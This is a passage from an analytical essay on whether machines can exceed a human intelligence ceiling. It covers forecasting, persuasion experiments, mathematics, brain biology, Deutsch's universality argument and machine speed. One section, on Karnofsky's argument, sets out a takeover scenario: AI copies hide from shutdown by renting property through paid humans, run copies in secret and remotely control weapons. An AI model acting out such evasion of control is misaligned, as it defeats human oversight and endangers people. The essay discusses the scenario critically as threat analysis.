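But the same research suggests that some questions leave little room for improvement. Sotala reports that superforecasters' score improved to 0.07 in the second year, which is what someone would get by giving the right answer a probability of about 81% every time. A perfect forecaster would score 0, which is only 0.07 better, while superforecasters were already 0.43 better than a guesser. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to right about questions like these, although the questions may have been easier that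 year, and harder ones could leave more room.

Sotala argues that AI could still do better. People's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, and even a superforecaster who had weighed many considerations about Saudi oil policy concluded that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". A machine could follow many more causes at once and research each one in a separate process. Superforecasters' predictions also became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%, so fine distinctions between probabilities contain information. These are good reasons to think that improvement is possible, but they don't show how large it would be.

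Direct comparisons between human forecasters and language models have so far been close. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still slightly ahead of the best language model on its ForecastBench questions. The superforecasters scored about 0.08 and the model about 0.10 on a version of the Brier scale where lower is better and guessing scores 0.25. The gap had been shrinking, and models have improved a lot since, so the order may have changed.

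A machine's victory in a single forecasting tournament would be weak evidence of greater ability, because if 500 equally good forecasters enter, chance decides who wins. A machine that stayed ahead over many seasons would show that there is room above human performance, but its advantage might come from reading every relevant article, updating its forecasts every hour and averaging hundreds of attempts at each question. A large team of people might match it with enough time, though perhaps not before the event being forecast.

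The Fragile Families Challenge (2020) is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that some human affairs are hard for any method to predict. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some outcomes and used them to score the predictions of 160 teams, many of which used complex machine learning.

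The best predictions explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth or less of the variation in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model with four variables, three of them about the mother. If much better predictions had been possible from the data, one might expect at least one of the 160 teams to have made them.

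The result doesn't prove that these lives were unpredictable. A few thousand families is a small sample for finding patterns among 13,000 variables, and the surveys may have missed what mattered most, such as a friend who helped with homework or a landlord who sold the building. Better data might allow better predictions, and a better learner might know which data to collect. But with the data the teams had, extra computation improved the predictions very little.

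### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman also doubted that greater intelligence would help much with manipulating people. As an example, they said that being more intelligent is a limited advantage in getting a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion much more thoroughly, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers measured persuasion by how much higher agreement was after a conversation with a persuader than after a neutral chat.

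To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best in each group could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

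| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages and make about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders separately, none did better than the AI's average.

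So there was room above the best human performance, at least in written conversations at normal speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. To see whether this explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version that had to write replies about as short and as slow as the debaters' replies. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

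This is strong evidence that the AI won mainly by supplying more information in the same time. Message for message, it did about as well as an excellent human debater. That comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the slowed-down AI had longer conversations (an average of 6.4 exchanges, against 4.7 for the coached debaters) but was instructed to provide a lot of information, which may not be the best strategy for short messages.

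People could also compensate for some of their slowness. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs, or three debaters typing answers to different points, could send much more information in 14 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people to work in teams and use simple tools, and the comparison with individual debaters doesn't show how well such a team would do.

These experiments also do not test persuasion against self-interest. People give up nothing when they change their opinion of a policy on a scale. The last experiment came closer. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children, but participants were giving from a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily,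 and by that standard a £1 bonus is even weaker evidence.

A test with people's savings would be hard to arrange because ethics committees would not allow it. Researchers could use smaller stakes, such as by trying to persuade participants to exchange a £10 voucher for a £5 one. If the AI still beat trained people, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why larger sums were different. Until someone runs such an experiment, their prediction about self-interest remains open, but a broader claim that people are already about as persuasive as anything could be looks wrong.

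### Mathematics

Mathematics clearly leaves room above human performance, because many problems that have answers remain unsolved. A machine can also beat the best humans at it without an answer key, because people can check a proof that none of them managed to find.

The Jacobian conjecture, which an AI model disproved, is a good example. It states that if a polynomial function from points to points has a Jacobian determinant that is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse it. Anyone can check a counterexample with routine algebra, by calculating the determinant and confirming that the function sends two different points to the same place. But mathematicians had looked for a proof or a counterexample for 87 years.

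Sotala wrote in 2017 that theorem-proving programs could often identify valid steps but not the ones worth taking, and that combining these programs with learned intuition might eventually make machines superhuman at mathematics. AlphaProof later combined the two in much this way, learning by trying out steps that another program checked.

A machine that solves an old problem is not necessarily more able than the people who had not solved it. Some problems stay open for decades because few specialists have tried them. The 60-year-old problem that Liam Price solved with ChatGPT may have had far less attention than the Jacobian conjecture, which many people seriously tried and failed to settle.

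A machine can also make far more attempts. Suppose a mathematician has a 1% chance of solving a problem with a year's work. Over 40 years, the chance of solving it is about a third. A machine with only a 0.1% chance per attempt has a more than 99% chance of success if it makes 5,000 attempts, which it may be able to do in a week. The machine is worse at each attempt but far more likely to solve the problem. Telling ability from persistence would require knowing how many attempts a system made and how many similar problems it failed to solve.

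Extra attempts are especially useful in mathematics because failures are easy to discard. A forecaster can't make 5,000 predictions about an election and keep the one that turns out to be right, and a canvasser can't repeat the same conversation until the other person donates. A machine that is no better than people on a single attempt may therefore far outperform them in mathematics but gain little advantage in forecasting or persuasion.

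The Jacobian result counts against the idea that people already extract nearly everything from the information they have, regardless of how the model found its answer. Finding a counterexample required no new measurement or experiment, and mathematicians had known the relevant definitions for generations.

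## What the limits of the human brain show

Evolution built the human brain under conditions that don't apply to machines. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and a brain has to live on the food its owner can find. Many writers therefore answer the ceiling claim with an argument like this:

1. Biological constraints keep human brains from being more capable.
2. Machines don't have to share those constraints.
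3. So machines can be much more capable than humans.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supports this reply by listing the advantages machines have over brains. Their components work faster than neurons, and signals travel between them faster. A machine can have more memory than a brain and more components than would fit in a skull. Engineers can also edit its software, copy it and let the copies share what they learn. Chalmers likewise thinks it unlikely, on the face of it, that human processing is even close to the limits of what is physically possible.

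The constraints are real, but biologists disagree about which of them actually stopped the brain from growing.

### Food, heat and birth

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) estimated the energy use per neuron in six species, from mice to humans, by dividing the glucose each species' whole brain uses by its number of neurons. The number of neurons varied more than 1,200-fold, but the energy use per neuron varied by only 40%. Brains used about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. At that rate, a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, needs about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts.

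The adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its mass. Children's brains use an even larger share, roughly 87% of resting energy in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

By Herculano-Houzel's estimate of the energy each neuron uses, a brain with twice as many neurons would need another 516 kilocalories a day. A large bar of chocolate provides that much today, but a forager could have needed hours of extra searching to find it. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague, Fonseca-Azevedo, later used a mathematical model to argue that the food early humans could gather limited how many neurons their brains could support. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the model bases its hourly calorie intake on ten living primates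 that eat mostly plants, whereas early humans probably ate more meat and fat.

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, doubts that energy set the limit on brain size. Blood brings the brain fuel and carries away heat, and he thinks the circulation could have evolved to move more blood at higher pressure. He cites an analysis suggesting that heat and energy alone would allow a brain at least ten times its present size. He also thinks the mother's pelvis is unlikely to be the limit. Human brains do most of their growing after birth, so a larger adult brain doesn't require an equally enlarged head at birth.

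Machines avoid these constraints because they aren't born and can get their energy from a power station. But if Hofman is right, a brain that wasn't limited by food or birth would still reach another limit on its size.

### Wiring a larger brain

Hofman believes that limit is the wiring. If each of U units has its own connection to every other unit, the number of connections is

C = U(U − 1)

so 100 units need 9,900 connections and 200 units need 39,800. Brains avoid most of this cost by grouping neurons into modules and connecting mainly those that are close together. Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to about a thousand others. A signal can then get from one module to any other in about two steps.

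The long fibres that connect distant regions take up a greater share of larger brains. These fibres make up the white matter, which fills about 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in humans. Hofman's formula predicts that it would fill half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibres. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but as *Biology, geometry and information* points out, fewer of them fit into the same space.

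Hofman calculates that the brain's processing capacity would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex could grow only by taking space from the structures beneath it, and the brain would become worse at combining information from its different parts.

He concludes that human evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". But his own figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres is two to three times the size of a modern human brain. Our brains are about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, so his calculation leaves room for almost as large an increase again. Size is a crude guide to ability, though. Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, but humans have more neurons in the cortex than any other mammal measured, about 16 billion according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*.

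Hofman's peak is also a limit on brains that follow the primate plan, so it may be only a local maximum. The fastest fibres carry a signal across the human cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre crosses a kilometre-wide data centre in about 5 microseconds, at least 200 times as quickly. Machines have wiring problems too, and engineers work hard to move data between chips. But a machine can be far larger than a brain before its delays match the brain's.

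### Slow components

Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with computer chips, which run at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second. Hofman reports an estimate that the brain's energy supply can support an average of only about seven signals a second along each fibre.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in computing power, because the brain does so much at once. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and if each passes on one signal a second, the brain handles 10¹⁴ signals a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. If one signal counts as one calculation, the chip has ten times the brain's computing power, not ten million times. Even that ratio is uncertain, because nobody knows how many calculations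 one signal at a synapse is equivalent to.

### Ten bits a second

People act even more slowly than their neurons would allow. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

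Faster fingers wouldn't help much, because people also take in information slowly. A deck of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, so memorising its order means taking in about 226 bits. The record holder did it in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected estimates for a dozen activities, from memorising binary digits at 5 bits a second to recognising objects at up to 50. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that nobody has a useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex, which helps to make decisions, needs a billion neurons to deal with the few bits that are left.

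Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting those would give a far higher figure, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

People might also learn a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems partly adapted to seeing lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, but specifying that change takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer for simple features such as the angles of lines, but it is less convincing for faces and accents, which people also learn without trying and which are much harder to describe.

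Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure intelligence. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate is how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second, given a set of possible actions. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves and thinks for five minutes. Choosing one move takes about 5 bits, so the rate is less than 0.02 bits a second. A beginner who thinks for five minutes has the same rate as a world champion, even though the champion chooses better moves.

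Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person's behaviour carries. If billions of neurons produce no more than that, the number of neurons isn't what limits the rate, and adding more might not raise it. This casts doubt on their reasoning that machines will excel at everything people do simply because computing power doubles every two years.

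Some suspect that the limit has to do with how the brain is organised. People can follow only one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. One explanation is that the earliest brains steered animals towards the smell of food. An animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for a brain that could follow several paths at once.

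A chess program can examine thousands of lines in parallel, which supports the claim that machines can escape human constraints. People may find those constraints much harder to escape. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, which "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass".

### Why evolution stopped where it did

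Chalmers's point that evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of intelligence with humans doesn't depend on knowing which constraint limited the human brain. Natural selection doesn't maximize intelligence, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence were exactly at the limit.

Bostrom goes further, suggesting that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Our ancestors became more intelligent gradually, so the first who could start one would have been only just intelligent enough. Civilisation then developed much faster than brains can evolve. People have farmed for about 12,000 years, or some 500 generations, which is little time for evolution to make us much more intelligent.

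Fossil skulls show that some people had brains of about the modern size 300,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. A defender of the ceiling could argue that evolution then had plenty of time to produce larger brains and didn't, so larger brains must have been no better. But natural selection favors a larger brain only if it increases the number of surviving children overall. Brains could therefore have stopped growing even if larger ones would have made people more intelligent.

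The benefits of intelligence also spread to other people. If a forager worked out a better way to catch fish, her neighbours could copy it, but only she had to feed the brain that thought of it. Natural selection would therefore favour less intelligence than was best for the group. A machine's designers can decide how much to spend on intelligence for different reasons.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, infers from the history of human evolution that evolution didn't need exponentially more work to produce substantial gains in intelligence. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, later steps should have taken much longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI should improve faster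 than human civilisation has, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

Yudkowsky calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified". The length of a period is a poor measure of how strongly evolution selected for intelligence during it, and there is no obvious unit for comparing the two gains. If the gains are measured by what each species could do, much of the later gain came from knowledge that people passed on to one another.

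Jacob Cannell, a blogger who writes about brains and AI, attributes the gap between chimpanzees and humans mainly to a brain three times as large and a longer childhood in which to train it, with little improvement in the underlying algorithm. He thinks the extra size helped so much because it made language possible, and with it the accumulation of knowledge. People already have language, so another threefold increase might bring nothing comparable, which gives less reason to expect machines to far surpass humans. Cannell may be right, but before language existed, no ape could have predicted what it would make possible. We may be equally bad at guessing what a brain larger than ours could do.

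### Trade-offs that might apply to any mind

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked in 2011 why people aren't already more intelligent. They argued that improving one mental ability usually weakens another, and that a person can also have too much of a single ability. Stimulants such as Ritalin, for example, tend to help people who find it hard to concentrate, but people who already concentrate well may do worse on them. An exceptional memory can also cause problems. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, could recall long lists many years later. But he found faces hard to recognise because he noticed every change of expression, and he struggled with abstract ideas.

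Some of these trade-offs would affect any mind, though machines could avoid those that come only from biology. Any system with limited time has to choose between looking closely and looking widely. For example, a lifeguard, human or robot, who watches one swimmer closely can't watch the rest of the beach equally well.

Trade-offs between mental abilities create a ceiling only when those abilities share a fixed supply of resources. A brain's supply is nearly fixed, because a person can't add neurons or double the brain's energy supply. A machine can be given more hardware and more energy. It can also keep an exact record in a database while a separate program looks for general patterns, so a perfect memory needn't interfere with abstract thought.

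People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, but this is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems. People who spend more on their houses also tend to spend more on their cars, because some people have more money, even though each pound can be spent only once. Likewise, a trade-off between memory and attention could exist in every brain and still be hard to see, because some brains are healthier overall.

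Hills and Hertwig give a good reason to expect little improvement from simple changes to the human brain: evolution has had a very long time to find the easy ones. The basic design of the cortex is much the same in all mammals, which *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests may mean it is "optimal in some sense". According to the same article, researchers have only a vague idea of what the design optimises, which might be the length of the wiring, the delay of signals or the volume of the brain. A design that is ideal for a small, light organ running on 20 watts may be a poor one for a machine without those limits.

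### Energy efficiency and a much larger machine

Cannell also argues that the brain is already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. Physics does set a minimum cost for erasing a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies of around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, about 17 million times the limit.

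Cannell doesn't think the brain could get near Landauer's limit. A computer that used so little energy would make constant mistakes, and it also has to send signals along wires, which takes far more energy than erasing bits. Once he allows for this, he finds little room for improvement. His conclusion depends on the minimum energy he assigns to wiring, which isn't set by a general law of physics. Optical fibres, for instance, carry signals over long distances with much less energy per metre than thin wires.

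Even if he is right that no machine can ever do more computing per watt than a brain, a machine using a million times as much power as a brain could do as much computing as a million brains. It would use 20 megawatts, less than many data centres use today. The limit would make intelligence expensive, but it wouldn't put a ceiling on it. It would rule out running a machine with the computing power of a million brains on a laptop battery. To gain much more computing power, an AI would need to get hold of more chips and electricity, which might slow down an intelligence explosion.

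A brain can also use efficient neurons inefficiently. When someone multiplies two ten-digit numbers by hand in five minutes, their brain uses about 6,000 joules. A chip can do the same calculation with roughly a billionth of a joule. Brains are much better suited to recognising a face or walking across a room, and Cannell could reply that those are the tasks that matter. But proving theorems and designing computers, like long multiplication, are too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for them.

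The 20-megawatt machine's gain in intelligence might not match its gain in computing power. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic view he calls the "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal improvement in performance takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If each improvement takes ten times as much, a millionfold increase in computing power brings only six improvements.

Six tenfold increases may still be a lot. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a millionfold increase would be about twelve times as large as the step from chimpanzees to humans. The comparison is very rough, since humans and chimpanzees differ in more than brain size, and Cannell would say that language made that step unusually valuable. But it shows that returns can diminish steeply and still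 leave a machine far ahead of us.

### How much ability a better brain would gain

Biology constrains human brains, and machines can escape most of those constraints. This implies that machines can be much more capable than humans only if escaping the constraints greatly increases ability. For example, a machine's brain can be larger than a human's because it doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, but that doesn't tell us how much more capable the extra size would make it.

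One can try to measure the gain by comparing people. The psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues reviewed 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 120 cubic centimetres) larger than average therefore scores about 3.6 IQ points higher on average. If this trend continued to Hofman's peak of 3,500 cubic centimetres, the gain would be about 60 points. There is no good reason to assume that the trend stays linear that far, and the correlation may partly reflect things such as childhood nutrition, which could affect both brain size and test scores.

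Stephen Hsu's estimate that people could be a hundred standard deviations more intelligent than average uses genes instead of brain size. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. In the simplest version of his calculation, there are n variants of equal effect, and each person has an even chance of getting the better form of each one. It is like tossing n coins and counting the heads. The average is n/2 and the standard deviation is √n/2, so a person with the better form of every variant would be

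(n/2) / (√n/2) = √n

standard deviations above average. With 10,000 variants, that is 100 standard deviations, which Hsu translated into an IQ of more than 1,000.

If the effects simply add up, no living person could be near the genetic maximum. Having all 10,000 better forms is like getting 10,000 heads in a row, which would never happen in the history of the species. Even the most intelligent person among billions would be only about six standard deviations above average, with around 5,300 of the better forms.

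But the effects may not keep adding up that far. Two variants that each help alone might do harm together. Some might raise intelligence by making neurons more active, and a brain with thousands of these could have constant seizures. Researchers also aren't sure how much of each measured effect is due to the variant itself. Parents provide both genes and the home, and genetic scores predict differences between siblings less well than those between strangers. Finally, IQ is only a ranking, so a score of 1,000 doesn't describe any particular ability.

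Animal breeding suggests that genetic effects can add up to take a trait far beyond its original range. In a 2014 experiment, researchers gave the same feed to a breed of chicken from 1957 and a commercial breed from 2005. At eight weeks, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much, which supports Hsu. But they are also prone to lameness and heart failure, which supports Hills and Hertwig. Weight is a much simpler trait than intelligence, however.

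Hsu's estimate, even if it were exactly right, is of what human brains could gain from better genes, not what a machine gains from more power or faster signals. Researchers can measure a machine's gains by building machines that differ in only one respect and comparing how well they perform. Andy Jones, an AI researcher, did this in 2021 with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained many programs with AlphaZero's method and gave them different amounts of computing power. A program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The advantage continued until the programs played perfectly, which took more computing power on larger boards.

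Hex has exact rules and a perfect strategy, so it can't show what extra computing power would do for science or for designing better machines. A similar experiment on those tasks would have to keep the training data and the algorithm the same, vary the computing power, and use problems that people haven't been able to solve.

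## Whether faster or more numerous minds escape the ceiling

A defender of the ceiling can accept that machines will think faster than people and exist in huge numbers, but still deny that they will understand anything people can't. The physicist David Deutsch defends a view like this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. If so, other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people could give themselves more of both.

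### The universal Turing machine

Deutsch relies on a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that moves along a paper tape divided into squares, reads the symbol in each square and follows a short table of rules. One such table adds 1 to a binary number. The machine starts at the rightmost digit. If the square holds a 1, it changes the 1 to 0 and moves one square left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes a 1 and stops. The machine turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps.

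A Turing machine follows a table of rules, such as rules for multiplying numbers or sorting names. Turing proved that a single machine, called a universal Turing machine, can do the work of all the others by reading another machine's table from its own tape and carrying out those rules. An ordinary computer is one too, except that its memory is finite. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, such a machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

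In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch points out that a person can imitate a universal Turing machine by doing mental arithmetic, so a brain can compute whatever the machine can. He adds that a brain can't compute anything more, because no model of computation is more powerful. People, chess programs and language models are all the same in this respect.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch's argument about people runs roughly like this:

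1. With enough time and memory, a human brain can run any program that another mind can run.
2. Understanding an explanation is a matter of running the right program.
3. People can get more speed and memory from computers, as they already do from pencil and paper.
4. So people can understand whatever any other mind can understand.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's answer that computers can supply speed and memory if those are all people lack. If people lack something else, Deutsch thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world has no explanation, which Deutsch likens to appealing to the supernatural.

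In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, Deutsch also considered special hardware, such as a part of the brain for mathematical insight. Any such part exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. A device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so surgeons could in principle implant one in someone born without that part.

Unlike many proponents of a ceiling, Deutsch has an answer to Yudkowsky's chimpanzee test, because he names a threshold that people have crossed and chimpanzees haven't. But Turing's result can't explain that threshold. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired its neurons in enough detail, so the difference between apes and people must lie mostly in their programs. A better program might then be as far above ours as ours is above an ape's.

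Deutsch denies this because he thinks the ability to create explanations arrived in a single jump, so a mind either has it or doesn't. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person". In the book, he allows that there could be several levels of universality and only tentatively assumes that there aren't. He also told Sana that nobody understands, even in principle, what kind of program makes a mind generally intelligent, which makes it hard to be confident that nothing could surpass such a program.

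Deutsch's charge that Rees appeals to the supernatural is weak for the same reason. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because no chimpanzee can understand it. Some explanations might likewise be too difficult for people, unless Deutsch is right that there is only one jump to make.

Patel objected that people differ too much. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults had such low literacy that they couldn't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that nearly all of them could learn quantum computing, but that their culture and interests haven't prepared them for it. He compared them to an English speaker who would like to know Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel then cited the correlation of about 0.8 between the IQs of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch answered that some unknown feature of how adults treat the twins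 might explain this. That is possible, but he has no particular feature in mind, and differences in the brain are a simpler explanation.

Even if Deutsch is right about all these people, his argument leaves room for enormous differences between universal explainers. Someone who can't add up a deposit slip would be one, and so would Deutsch, the founder of quantum computing. A machine could then be as far ahead of Deutsch in what it achieves as he is of that person, and still be the same type of mind.

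### Following a program without understanding it

A person can run a program without understanding it, like the clerk who works through a chess program by hand. The philosopher John Searle made this point about language in 1980. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the characters, without understanding any Chinese.

A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies this to Einstein's remark, which Deutsch quotes, that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The commenter argues that the pencil helped because Einstein put the important results back into his head and reasoned further with them. If a calculation is too large for that, any understanding belongs to the person and the paper together. The commenter adds that a kindergartner could learn to move the symbols of formal logic around without knowing why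 anyone does so, but couldn't work out the rules again after forgetting them.

On a fair reading of his book, Deutsch never equates computing with understanding, since he treats the ability to explain as a separate jump. The universal Turing machine therefore supports only the first step of his argument. Turing's results don't show that a human mind can come to understand every program it could run.

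Enlarging the mind is one way around the problem. The commenter accepts that if engineers gradually added hardware to his brain, and the hardware's work felt like his own thinking, he might come to understand anything. He doubts that he could then explain what he understood to the person he is now.

### An explanation that takes a million years

Universality also doesn't account for how long a computation takes. In 2016, three computer scientists used a supercomputer to prove that however someone colours the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, at least one Pythagorean triple will be all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A person reading 20 characters a second without sleeping would need about 300,000 years to finish it.

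Deutsch could say that this proof is a list of cases and not an explanation. People do understand the much shorter program that produced it, and why they can trust the result. Good explanations are often far shorter than the facts they cover. Newton's law of gravity, for example, fits on one line. But nobody knows whether every truth has a short explanation. If an explanation takes a million years to follow and no one can shorten it, humans can understand it only in principle.

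Even if Deutsch is right about what people can do in principle, a mind could still have what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, because that only requires doing what people can't do in practice. A machine that could relate a thousand ideas at once would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, even though in Deutsch's terms it would merely have more memory.

Deutsch adds that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. They may eventually do so, but nobody can yet connect a computer to a brain closely enough for the two to think as one. A person who did this would also be far more capable than any human alive today. Deutsch's argument therefore supports the claim that people could keep up with machines, but not the claim that both would stop near the present human level.

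### Hundreds of millions of human-level minds

Even if there is a ceiling, and no machine will ever think better than the best people, a company could still make many copies of one that thinks as well as they do.

Deutsch doubts that copies of a mind would be worth much. When his interviewers at Sana asked about a billion minds as good as his, he said that two might be an advantage. He argued that people are valuable because they differ, and that exact copies would all compete for the same job. This is a good argument that each copy would earn little, but it doesn't show that the copies would achieve little together. If a town had a thousand identical plumbers, their wages would fall, but they would fix its pipes sooner. Copies also needn't stay alike, since one could study chemistry while another studied law.

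In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that human-level machines could overpower humanity by numbers alone. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

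10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times as many as there are people in the US armed forces and reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions.

Karnofsky argues that people might fail to switch the machines off, because the machines could persuade or pay others to rent property for them and then run copies there in secret. They could also control robots and weapons remotely, so they wouldn't need bodies of their own.

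Karnofsky's figures depend heavily on how much less computing power it takes to run a system than to train it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as he assumes, there would be about three million copies at first, which is a lot but too few to rival humanity. Ability also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of minds, as Kasparov's win against the public showed. Copies of one program might cooperate better than strangers on a website, but Karnofsky doesn't show how much better.

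He also assumes that the machines would all work together against people. If many of them sided with their owners or with rival governments, the comparison of numbers would be very different. His argument shows that a ceiling on ability is not enough to make machines safe, because people can lose to opponents who are no cleverer than they are, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

### How much sooner a fast thinker finishes

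Machines might also think much faster than people. The benefit depends on how much of a project consists of thinking. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and the formula that bears his name is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that goes into the part someone can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for an experiment. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster needs only about 13 hours for the thinking, but it still has to wait 20 weeks, so it finishes in about a fifth of the time. Thinking a million times faster instead would save only another 13 hours.

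| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 48 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 |

Chollet claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed that processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research by at most a factor of 5, and that researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast might speed it up by a factor of 50.

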